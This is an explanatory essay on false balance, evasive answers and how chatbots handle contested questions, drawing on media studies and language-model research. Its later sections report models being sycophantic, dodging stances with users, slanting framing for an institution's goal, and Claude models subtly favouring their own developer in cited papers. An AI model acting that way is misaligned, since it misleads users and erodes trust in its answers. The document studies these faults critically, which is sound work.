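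About 53% of the 340 articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to what scientists thought. About 6% emphasised doubts about human-caused warming, and 6% presented only the case for it. In a typical balanced article, the *Washington Post* in 1995 quoted Piers Corbyn, who worked for a London weather forecasting firm. He predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the theory of man-made warming as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

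In 1988 and 1989, most coverage emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Balanced articles became the majority from 1990, when a small group of sceptics became prominent in the news and government officials began to cite them. Newspapers therefore started presenting the question as evenly divided while climate scientists were growing more confident of the answer.

The study also covered 367 articles about what to do. About 78% gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and compulsory. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists agreed that governments should take immediate and mandatory action. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that newspapers had a false balance problem, but objected that the study confused scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. This is a good objection,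 because whether to make emissions cuts compulsory depends partly on values. Unlike the 53% figure, the 78% figure is therefore mostly not evidence of false balance.

Boykoff and Boykoff analysed articles but did not question readers, so they could not show that balanced coverage changed anyone's mind. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) pointed out that surveys had repeatedly found that Americans believed greenhouse gases were changing the climate. Testing how balanced coverage affects people's beliefs requires an experiment.

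### What balanced comments do to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people all the information they needed to recognise false balance. He showed each of 393 Americans one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl analysed answers from the same panel.

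| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

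Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. On the carbon tax, the supporter wrote that the matter was "as clear as economics gets", while the dissenter called both policies ineffective.

The comments made people perceive much less agreement among economists on the carbon tax and taxi fares, but had little effect on the other two statements. People who read the comments were also less likely to think economists agreed enough on those two issues to guide government policy. Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to how much agreement people perceived. Even a neutral list of two views has to put one first, and the order of the comments did affect whether people thought there was enough agreement to act on. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.25 if the supporter's comment came first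 and 2.87 if the dissenter's did.

Koehler measured perceived agreement in three ways. The effect was clear when he asked people how much the economists agreed, but too weak to rule out chance when he asked how many of 20 more economists would support the statement. The comments may therefore have changed how impressive 93% seemed more than how people understood the number.

Koehler had found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. People estimated a film's overall score out of 100 from the numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews, and some also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews. In the first experiment, the excerpts lowered the average estimate for acclaimed films only from 90.0 to 88.4. In the third, where people had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score, the average was 84.0 with the excerpts and 88.9 without. Estimates for mediocre films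 hardly changed in either experiment. These effects are modest, but he suspects they would be larger in ordinary news, where quotations attract more attention than a background remark about what most experts think.

One possible explanation is that readers don't allow for how the comments were chosen. In an older study, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard judged guards in general more harshly, even if they knew he was unusually cruel. A reader who sees a quote from one of the 2% may similarly treat that person as a typical economist. Another explanation is that two opposing comments divide the question into two sides and pull the reader's estimate towards the middle. Or the conflict may make the whole subject feel uncertain. Koehler did not design the experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

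Later experiments used topics on which people have stronger opinions. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, asked 714 Americans to estimate how many climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. Four of the five groups first read a mock news article that presented mainstream scientists and then contrarian ones.

| What people read first | Average estimate of agreement |
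|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| The article | 63.5% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| A statement that 97% of climate scientists agree, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the explanation and the statement, then the article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered the estimate by about five points. It had no statistically significant effect on whether people accepted human-caused warming, trusted climate scientists or supported climate policies. A single balanced article may therefore mislead readers about what scientists think without changing the readers' own views much, though repeated exposure could have a larger effect.

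### Stating the weight of evidence

The usual remedy is *weight-of-evidence reporting*, in which a journalist presents conflicting views but also finds out and reports where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. The journalism researcher Sharon Dunwoody recommended it in 2005, and the BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR later adopted similar principles. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes Boyce Rensberger's view that balanced science coverage means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

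In Cook and colleagues' experiment, stating the 97% figure more than offset the effect of the article. Some of that gain may reflect memory, since people who have just read "97%" can repeat it without being convinced. In three further experiments, Imundo and David Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of expert agreement on climate change even when a mainstream view appeared beside them. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. Estimates did not drop among people who afterwards read a statement about the weight of evidence.

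These results seem to conflict with Koehler's, because his participants had exact percentages and the comments still misled them, but the experiments made different comparisons. Koehler had no group that read the comments without the percentages, so he could not measure how much the percentages helped. Cook and colleagues could not measure how much harm the article did after the 97% statement, because no group read the statement without the article. It may well be that the figures remove most of the distortion and the paired comments put some of it back.

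In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested giving the better-supported side more speakers as another possible way to convey the weight of evidence. In three experiments, 887 people, nearly all students in Germany, watched a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters and three deniers of the science or five supporters and one denier. The debate made people less willing to get vaccinated, and the five-to-one panel did not reliably reduce this effect.

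A short warning about false balance worked slightly better. In both experiments that included it, people who read the warning beforehand lost less confidence in the vaccine and less of their intention to get it. A speaker who directly answered the denier's claims helped most.

Television debates differ from chatbot conversations, but someone writing a reply can still learn from this. Giving the weaker view a shorter paragraph probably isn't enough. It is better to state how much support each view has and explain what is wrong with the weaker one, as in "some parents believe that vaccines cause autism, but researchers who looked for a link in large groups of children didn't find one". This reply mentions both views and leaves little doubt about which to believe.

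### Language models and sceptical users

AI developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, which can make the chatbots *sycophantic*, meaning that they tell each user what that user seems to want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot might state a scientific finding plainly to most people but tell a sceptic that there are many perspectives on it.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in three small, freely available models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions concerned climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others contained a common myth that the model should correct. Cheon kept each question the same but presented it either alone or with the user expressing concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism, and collected 135,000 replies.

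Cheon used an automated judge to score the replies from 0 to 3 for false balance and for faithfulness to the scientific consensus. Cheon also counted how often the replies used phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or suggested two equal sides. As a further check, a judge compared pairs of replies to the same question and chose the one that asserted the consensus more strongly.

None of the models gave falsely balanced answers in these single replies, and the judge's false balance scores stayed near zero however sceptical the user was. On climate change, Llama became firmer with sceptics. Its rate of consensus-asserting phrases rose from 0.066 to 0.185, and the judge chose Llama's reply to the strong sceptic as the firmer one in 63.6% of pairs. Qwen also asserted the consensus somewhat more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral barely changed.

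Mistral's steadiness may not mean much, because the model may have barely registered the user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but at most 72% of the time for Mistral.

Other results were less reassuring. When the user was strongly sceptical, Llama corrected vaccine myths slightly less strongly, although it corrected climate myths more strongly. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, its average assertiveness score barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its score fell by 0.38 points on factual questions and rose by 0.50 on myths. Qwen's score fell by 0.22. A model that gives a firm first answer may therefore still become less firm as the conversation continues.

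The study collected many replies, but from only three models, all much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots of 2026. Each model responded differently, so a fourth might differ again. The automated judge was too coarse to detect small changes, and the results for longer conversations come from few questions. Counting phrases can also miss a reply that gives each side a paragraph without saying that the sides are equal. The study is good evidence that sceptical users don't always push models into false balance, but it can't show how often today's chatbots produce it.

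Another study, *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), tested language models on questions without a consensus and found that they gave balanced and varied answers when they responded directly, but often took definite positions when they had to judge other answers. As judges, they favoured watching sport on television because it is convenient, and tended to say no when asked whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, although studies have mixed results. A model that lists several perspectives may therefore not treat them equally when it ranks essays or search results. This doesn't make its balanced answers dishonest, since judging requires a choice that an ordinary reply doesn't.

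### When a list of views is the honest answer

Listing views is often the most useful thing a speaker can do. Someone undecided about abortion may never have heard a careful argument for one side, and a fair list gives her one. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) describes diversity of perspectives as a democratic value when it reflects the real range of informed views on a contested issue. It becomes a problem when a writer treats a fringe position as just another informed view. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality in its rules for its models.

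Leaving out a serious view can mislead as much as including a weak one. A reply that gives only the case for a higher minimum wage implies there is no good case against it. In tests by Adas and colleagues, models often supported their answers on matters of opinion with selected arguments and ignored opposing views. Across all topics and models, at most 11% of replies contained balanced reasoning, and in most conditions none did. The researchers had asked for yes-or-no answers, which discourages balance, so the models may do better in ordinary conversation. On abortion and LGBT rights, however, the models tended to avoid a yes or no and present more than one side.

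An answer to a factual question should sometimes include minority views too. A doctor who blamed ulcers on stress in the mid-1980s could still have mentioned the new evidence that a bacterium caused them, and said that this was a minority view. A view with no good evidence may also be worth mentioning if the listener has probably heard it, as long as the speaker says why it is wrong.

Equal space is accurate when support is about equal. The three main theories of ethics each attract about a third of philosophers, so a paragraph on each gives a fair picture. Early abortion is a harder case, because philosophers lean heavily one way but both sides have serious arguments. A speaker can reasonably give the arguments equal space, as long as she doesn't present this as a summary of what philosophers believe.

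## Open refusals and replies that only look like answers

A speaker who says "there are many perspectives" may be describing a real debate or keeping her own verdict to herself. Her listener can't tell which unless she explains why she isn't taking a side. People commonly give four explanations, and they often give one when they mean another.

| Explanation | What makes it true | A false use of it |
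|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | The speaker has no answer | An official who supervised a recount says it about who won |
| "Nobody knows." | Nobody has a well-supported answer | A tobacco executive says it about whether smoking causes cancer |
| "It depends on your values." | People who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree | A teacher says it about whether vaccines cause autism |
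| "I won't say." | The speaker has an answer and is choosing to withhold it | A minister who hasn't read a report says it to seem well informed |

A speaker who says that nobody knows can help her listener by explaining why. In *Answers and evasions*, Clayman (2001) quotes a cancer researcher who did this in 1985. An interviewer asked whether a new treatment might also help with multiple sclerosis or AIDS, and he replied, "We haven't yet begun to explore that." "I can't say" is less helpful, because it could mean either that the speaker doesn't know or that somebody has told her to keep quiet.

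A speaker who means "I won't say" but gives one of the other explanations tells her listener something false. If a teacher with a firm view on abortion tells her class "I don't know what I think", she is lying. "It depends on your values" is harder to recognize as misleading, because whether abortion should be legal can fairly be said to depend on your values. But if a pupil asks what she thinks, the answer depends on her own values, which she knows. Telling him that it depends on his falsely implies that she has no answer of her own. She could truthfully say "I keep my opinion out of class" instead.

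### How politicians avoid questions

The psychologist Peter Bull studied 33 televised interviews with the British party leaders Margaret Thatcher, Neil Kinnock, John Major and Paddy Ashdown. He counted a response as a reply only if it gave the information the interviewer had asked for, and as a *non-reply* if it gave none. On average, the leaders replied to 46% of questions. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) reports that across five studies Bull reviewed, politicians replied to 39–46% of questions and other people to 70–89%. Some responses fall in between, and *Broadcast Political Interviews* lists answers by implication, incomplete replies and replies that the interviewer interrupts.

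Bull and his colleagues sorted non-replies into twelve kinds. The replies below are invented.

| Kind of non-reply | Reply to "Will you raise the minimum wage?" |
|---|---|
| Ignores the question | "Crime has fallen by a tenth." |
| Acknowledges it without answering | "That's a very important question." |
| Questions the question | "What do you mean by 'raise'?" |
| Attacks the question | "That's a silly thing to ask." |
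| Makes it personal | "You've never run a business." |
| Declines to answer | "I won't discuss that before the budget." |
| Makes a political point | "The last government let wages fall." |
| Gives an incomplete reply | "For apprentices, yes." |
| Repeats an earlier answer | "As I said, we're on the side of workers." |
| Claims to have answered already | "I've dealt with that." |
| Apologises | "I'm sorry, I know people want to hear about this." |
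| Takes the question too literally | "Not personally. Parliament does that." |

Only "I won't discuss that before the budget" is plainly an open refusal. In Bull's measure, it counts the same as the others because none of them gives what the interviewer asked for. A low reply rate therefore shows that politicians often don't answer, but not how often they hide the fact that they aren't answering.

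Clayman, a sociologist, drew that distinction after studying more than 100 news interviews from the United States and England. In *overt* evasion, the interviewee admits that she is leaving the question. The admission makes the evasion more noticeable, but she can limit the damage by asking permission to change the subject, promising to be quick or giving a reason. People who refuse to answer altogether nearly always give a reason, and it usually places the responsibility elsewhere. They say, for example, that they lack the information, that the programme is too short or that it is too early to comment.

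Some of these reasons are hard to believe. In 1985 an interviewer asked the physicist Rosalyn Yalow why, if nuclear waste was so easy to dispose of, nobody was doing it. She said she couldn't answer "all these scientific questions in one minute", then used her time to dispute a claim about cancer near the Three Mile Island power station. She refused openly, but lack of time may not have been her only reason.

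In *covert* evasion, the interviewee avoids the question without admitting it. One technique is to answer a slightly narrower question. In 1995 an interviewer on *60 Minutes* pressed John Deutch, the US deputy secretary of defence, on whether chemical weapons had affected American troops in the Gulf War. Deutch said there had been no "widespread" use. Asked about any use at all, he denied "offensive" use by Iraqi troops. Asked whether American troops had been exposed in any way, he went back to the word "widespread". Clayman points out that Deutch may not have had the evidence for a flat denial. If so, he would have informed viewers better by saying "we can't rule it out".

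Covert evasion appeals to speakers mainly because listeners may not notice it. But if they do, the speaker looks devious, and she can't excuse changing the subject while pretending that she hasn't.

### When listeners don't notice

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested how often listeners miss a covert evasion. They staged a political debate in which one speaker always gave the same answer about universal health care, and they changed only the question before it. The answer began "I'm glad you asked me that", according to their summary in The Jury Expert. Listeners then tried to identify the question from four options. In one experiment, 243 people also rated the speaker from 1 to 6 for qualities such as honesty and likeability.

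| Topic of the question | Listeners who identified it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 82% | 3.46 |
| Illegal drug use | 54% | 3.28 |
| The War on Terror | 70% | 2.75 |

Switching from drugs to health care lowered the speaker's ratings only slightly, and the difference could easily be chance. About a quarter of listeners thought the question had been about health care. The switch from terrorism was too obvious, and listeners rated him lower for it.

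Listeners' goals also mattered. In an experiment with 333 people, 39% of those without special instructions identified the drugs question. The figure was 25%, no better than guessing, among those told to think about whether they liked the speakers, and 69% among those told to check whether the speakers answered. In another experiment, keeping the question on the screen raised the figure from 39% to 88%.

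Remembering a question isn't quite the same as noticing that somebody avoided it. All four experiments also used the same answer about health care. But they suggest why politicians dodge questions. In an experiment with 275 people, a speaker who smoothly answered the wrong question scored 3.24, while one who answered the right question with a lot of "um"s and pauses scored 2.78.

Unlike these listeners, a chatbot user can usually still see her question above the reply. But she has to look back and compare the two, which she may not do if the reply is long and friendly.

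People also see evasion where there isn't any. David Clementson analysed transcripts of 14 presidential debates and found that two-thirds of accusations of question-dodging had no merit, as Intagliata reported for *Scientific American*. Impatience may explain some false accusations. Clayman describes a British politician who was asked about the attractions of making unemployed people work for their benefits. He spent three sentences criticising the alternatives before he turned to the attractions, so somebody who stopped listening after two sentences would have thought he was dodging.

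### Sorting clear replies from unclear ones

Researchers have begun to train software to recognise replies like these. Thomas and colleagues built a collection called CLARITY from 287 interviews with George W. Bush, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They split the interviews into 3,445 question-and-answer pairs, and human annotators put each answer into one of three classes. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

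| Class | Definition | Reply to "Have you seen my chocolates?" | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | States the requested information | "The kids ate them." | 31% |
| Ambivalent reply | Looks like an answer but has more than one possible meaning | "The children were in your room this morning." | 59% |
| Clear non-reply | Openly gives no answer | "I don't know." | 10% |

The scheme also has nine narrower categories. Ambivalent replies include hints, partial answers and answers that are too general. Two other ambivalent kinds don't answer at all: *dodging* ignores the question, and *deflection* starts on the subject and then moves to a different point. Clear non-replies include refusals, claims of ignorance and requests for clarification. The presidents dodged or deflected 1,085 times and openly declined 145 times, so they avoided questions covertly more than seven times as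 often as they openly declined.

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the researchers based on CLARITY in 2026. SemEval is a series of contests in which teams build systems to analyse language. The organisers scored each system by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each class, this measure combines the share of the class's examples that the system finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. It then averages the results across classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

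The best system, from the team TeleAI, scored 0.89 on the three broad classes. It used a language model to choose one of the nine narrower categories, then worked out the broad class from that. On the nine categories it scored 0.68, which only equalled a model the organisers had trained earlier. People find the narrower categories difficult too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement among the annotators was 0.64 on the three classes and 0.48 on the nine.

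Open refusals are easier to recognise than replies that only look like answers. Syed and Pedersen (2026), in *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, found that their system never mistook a clear non-reply for a clear reply. Of its 55 errors on the final test, 36 were confusions between clear and ambivalent replies. Tentative wording such as "I believe" sometimes led it to treat a direct answer as ambivalent, so it could penalise an honest hedge.

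These systems measure clarity, which is different from honesty. A president who falsely says "I don't know" has given a clear non-reply. The hint about the children is ambivalent, but it misleads nobody if everyone in the house understands it. Thomas and colleagues warn against using the labels as proof that a politician is deceptive.

### How chatbots avoid taking a stance

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven language models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and 400 posts expressing opinions that the writers expected to be unpopular. Each model first evaluated a post as a stranger's, then responded to it as a message from the user. Comparing the two responses shows when a model leaves out a judgment it can produce, whether or not it really has opinions.

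In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as a man who had been a jerk at college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict him. When the post came from a stranger, the model called this highly unethical. When it came from the user, the model said only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial and that jurors should be impartial. When the researchers added that the user had been feeling sad, the model replied that the experience must have been intense.

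Across the personal conflicts, the models withheld between 28% of their critical judgments (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) when they addressed the user. With the unpopular opinions, they often took no stance at all. Li and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found four patterns:

- *Responding to the safest part.* All the models did this. If a user accused political groups of hypocrisy and mentioned hostile comments online, a model might reply that online discussions can become heated.
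- *Rephrasing.* Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on this most. It repeated the user's opinion in other words, often adding "it's a complex issue" or "there are many perspectives".
- *Showing concern.* DeepSeek-V3 did this most consistently, telling users that their feelings were "real and valid" without saying anything about the opinion.
- *Asking questions.* GPT-5 also asked open-ended questions that moved the conversation away from the opinion.

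These differences between models are impressions, because Li and colleagues didn't count how often each pattern occurred. They did count how often a model stopped taking a stance. GPT-5 took no stance with the user on 23.5% of the posts it had partly agreed with when a stranger wrote them, and on 17.6% of those it had disagreed with.

Telling a model about the user's mood often had a large effect. When GPT-4o was told that the user was angry, it replaced its disagreement with no stance 63 percentage points more often. That figure comes from only about 38 posts, because GPT-4o seldom disagreed to begin with. Claude's stances on opinions hardly changed when the researchers supplied the mood as background information. But when users themselves said they were distressed, Claude withheld 16 percentage points more of its criticisms of their conduct.

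One weakness of the comparison between strangers and users is that the researchers asked the models to evaluate the stranger's post but sent the user's post without any request. Someone who writes "I think weddings are a waste of money" may not want a verdict, and a friend who replies "I hear you" isn't being evasive. The comparison between moods is more convincing because the user's post came without a request each time. A second weakness is that all seven models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

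Replying with a question can be honest if the answer would affect the verdict. If a user asks whether he was wrong to miss his sister's wedding, it is sensible to ask first whether he was ill, but probably not what weddings mean to him. Confident wording doesn't reliably show that a reply takes a side. The models used words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" more often when they took no stance than when they disagreed.

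### Is it always better to decline openly?

Declining openly has disadvantages. Clayman notes that an audience that notices a refusal will look for an explanation, and often concludes that the speaker has something to hide. A refusal can also cause offence. When an interviewer asked the Labour politician Peter Shore whether he would serve in a cabinet committed to giving up Britain's nuclear weapons, he replied, "I will not answer that question", and gave no reason. Clayman thinks such a reply can come across as an attack on the question and on the person who asked it.

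A skilled dodger may lose less trust than this. Rogers and Norton's speaker lost almost none by changing the topic from drugs to health care. But none of their speakers openly declined to answer, so we can't tell from the experiments how much trust an honest refusal would have lost them.

A refusal can reveal the opinion that the speaker wanted to hide. Suppose 20 of a town's 100 teachers oppose legal abortion, and all 20 decline to answer when pupils ask for their views. Of the other 80, 72 say they support legal abortion and 8 decline. Opponents make up 20 of the 28 teachers who decline, so a pupil whose teacher declines can work out that there is a 71% chance the teacher is an opponent. If all 100 teachers declined, that chance would stay at 20%.

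This is why it helps to have a general policy and to tell people about it. In 1996 an interviewer asked Robert Rubin, the US Treasury secretary, which way interest rates were going. Rubin replied that his policy for three and a half years had been not to comment on what markets would do. Clayman considers this one of the least hostile ways to refuse, because it isn't aimed at the interviewer. A policy also conceals the speaker's opinion, as long as he sticks to it even when an answer would please people.

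Some speakers leave their answer unstated because they want listeners to guess it. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) gives the hypothetical example of a radio host who is asked whether Bill Clinton is guilty of treason and replies that he has never said so, but many people have. He makes the accusation but can still deny having made it.

The main advantage of openly declining is that the listener knows she still needs an answer. If a doctor says "I don't discuss abortion, but my colleague does", his patient can go to the colleague. But if he only talks vaguely about how personal the decision is, she may go home thinking that doctors have nothing more to tell her. The people who didn't notice the dodge in Rogers and Norton's debates were worse off, because many of them no longer remembered what the question was.

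Openly declining to answer is usually better than pretending to answer, though it is no substitute for stating a known fact. There are exceptions, because a refusal can itself reveal the answer. Suppose a woman's brother has told her in confidence that he is gay, and a colleague asks her whether he is. "I'd rather not say" could give him away, so she might reasonably change the subject and hope that nobody notices. Rogers and Norton mention a more ordinary case, in which someone asks a co-worker for an opinion on a new outfit. If the co-worker replies "I won't say", she is open about declining but makes it fairly clear that she doesn't like the outfit.

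## Withholding the verdict without withholding the information

A speaker who openly declines to answer is honest about declining, but her listener still has a question to settle. The *information condition* requires a speaker who gives no verdict to leave the listener better able to reach one. A chatbot that says only "I don't take positions on abortion" has declined openly but fails this condition.

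Genetic counsellors have long followed a similar rule, called *nondirectiveness*. They advise people on decisions such as whether to test a pregnancy for an inherited disease, but try not to recommend a choice. According to *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name*, a nondirective counsellor provides accurate, full and unbiased information and also helps people work towards their own decisions. *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland* warns against giving patients a lot of information and then sitting back, because they may find the counsellor indifferent and feel abandoned.

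### What the listener needs

Suppose a voter asks whether her state should raise its minimum wage from $10 to $11.25 an hour, and the speaker doesn't want to recommend a policy. The replies below use the invented figures from the earlier example of Ana and Ben.

| What to supply | Example |
|---|---|
| The relevant facts | "The state expects 96,000 workers to earn $2,500 more a year and 4,000 to lose their jobs." |
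| The strongest arguments on each side | "Supporters say that full-time work should pay enough to live on. Opponents say that the law shouldn't cost the least skilled workers their only job." |
| How experts divide | "Leading economists are split on whether a higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs." |
| What would change the answer | "In dollars, the gains are bigger unless more than about 11,000 people would lose their jobs. Even at 4,000, you might say no if you count a dollar lost with a job as more than three dollars of extra pay." |
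| The reason for declining | "I don't recommend policies, because I advise people from every party." |

If a reply has room for only two sentences, the most useful facts are usually the ones the listener is least likely to know. The German sociologist Max Weber said in his 1917 lecture *Science as Vocation* that a useful teacher's primary task is to teach students to recognise "inconvenient" facts, meaning those that are awkward for their own political opinions. A supporter of the higher wage has probably heard about the 96,000 workers who would gain from it, but perhaps not about the 4,000 who would lose their jobs.

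Doctors have tested this kind of help on a large scale. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website that helps a patient choose between options such as surgery and medication. *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring* gives seven criteria that a resource must meet to qualify, including listing the options, describing the good and bad features of each, and helping patients work out which features matter most to them.

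*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review of 209 trials with 107,698 participants, compared decision aids with usual care. People who used the aids scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point scale of knowledge and were almost twice as likely to judge risks accurately. They were probably also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. These results show that good information helps patients, but the trials didn't compare the aids with a doctor's recommendation, so they don't show whether withholding a verdict also helps.

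### True statements that mislead

A speaker can give no verdict, say only true things and still leave the listener worse informed. Suppose a woman wonders whether last year's minimum wage rise cost jobs in her town. She thinks it is as likely as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. There are two relevant pieces of evidence. The town's payroll records are four times as likely to look as they do if the rise cost jobs as if it didn't, so they multiply the odds by 4. The number of job advertisements is half as likely if the rise cost jobs, so it halves the odds. (This assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.)

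| What she hears | Odds that the rise cost jobs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither piece | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Both pieces | 1 × 4 × ½ = 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Only the payroll records | 1 × 4 = 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Only the job advertisements | 1 × ½ = 1 to 2 | 33% |

An official who knows both could tell her, "I won't say whether it cost jobs, but here are the figures for job advertisements." He gives no verdict and says nothing false, but she ends up at 33% when the evidence supports 67%. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant, whether or not its individual statements are true. By that definition, the official has badly misled her.

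He would have misled her less by saying nothing, because 50% is closer to 67% than 33% is. American securities law draws a similar line. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. The company had not discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, and its shares later fell 41% when it announced a drop in storage contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule the investors relied on covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is true as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, quoted by SCOTUSblog, gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. He makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it, and tells a half-truth if he says that he had dessert.

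The information condition is stricter than this rule. An official who tells the woman nothing hasn't told her a half-truth, but he has left her no better able to answer her question.

Naming both pieces of evidence may not be enough either. If the official says "the payroll records point one way and the job advertisements point the other", she may assume that they cancel out and stay at 50%. He also needs to tell her that the payroll records are the stronger evidence. A fair reply can therefore lean towards one side, as long as it moves the listener about as far as the evidence itself would.

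### How order and wording tilt a reply

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models slant a reply when given a fixed set of facts. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which somebody faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Each model summarised the facts twice, first as a neutral adviser and then on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing sales. The researchers tested 12 model versions from the GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families.

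Even with a goal, the models included about 99% of the facts on each side. But they tended to put the favourable facts earlier, and all 12 described the facts in language that suited the goal better. For example, calling a possible cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it sound small. The effect was close to zero for most models in legal scenarios and strongest in those about the media, workplaces and finance. Somebody checking only whether a reply mentions both sides would have missed nearly all of this. But the models had instructions to serve a goal, so the experiment doesn't show that they slant replies without one.

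Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found a slant that nobody had asked for. A user with an interesting job describes a better-paid but duller offer from another company. She asks only for relevant research papers with two-sentence summaries. The researchers changed only the names of the two companies in her message.

In 50% of its replies about a job offer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their jobs more meaningful. It cited the paper in 15% of replies when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the same paper so that leaving sounded slightly more attractive when Anthropic was the new employer. The other Claude models the researchers tested leaned the same way overall, while OpenAI's models showed no such bias and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Most models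 mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of replies. The exception was Fable 5, which raised a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic.

The user in this test would have received a list of relevant papers and no recommendation, which looks like restraint. She could have detected the slant only by sending the same message many times with the company names switched.

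### How a model's own position affects its advice

A company's name shouldn't affect which papers a model cites, so the slant in that test is clearly a fault. A slant is harder to detect on a contested question, because there is no agreed answer to compare the reply with. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by first finding out which side each model would pick.

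They wrote two opposing answers to each of 220 questions. Fifty questions concerned public policy, 50 moral dilemmas, 50 social conventions, 50 choices in software engineering and 20 how far to trust AI. They tested six models in four ways, starting a new conversation each time:

- *Forced choice.* The model had to pick a side. The researchers repeated this six times per question and treated the result as the model's own position.
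- *Advocacy.* The model had to make the strongest case for a given side.
- *Hypothetical.* The user said that somebody had asked her the question, said which way she was leaning and asked for help thinking it through.
- *Advice.* The user asked for the same help with a decision of her own.

Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported. The researchers set the signs so that positive scores favoured the side the model had picked. Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* the score when she leans against it. The model's *own influence* is (*a* + *b*)/2, and the *ask influence*, the effect of the user's lean, is (*a* − *b*)/2.

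A model that always backs the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. Asked whether governments should cancel student debt on a large scale, Grok 4.6 answered "No" whichever way the user leaned. Both replies that the researchers print scored +4, so for that pair its own influence is 4 and its ask influence is 0.

The advocacy test resembles the usual industry check for political bias, which compares how well a model handles mirrored requests. All six models argued either side at nearly full strength in this test, but they behaved very differently when a user asked for help thinking a question through. The first three columns of figures below cover the hypothetical test on public policy, and the last covers it on all five topics.

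| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict | Replies criticising the user's side that stated a view as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% | 1% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% | 0% |

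Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported whatever the user already thought. Doing so can fail the information condition even if the model's own position has no effect. A user who leans towards cancelling student debt and hears mainly reasons to cancel it is in the same position as the woman who heard only about the job advertisements.

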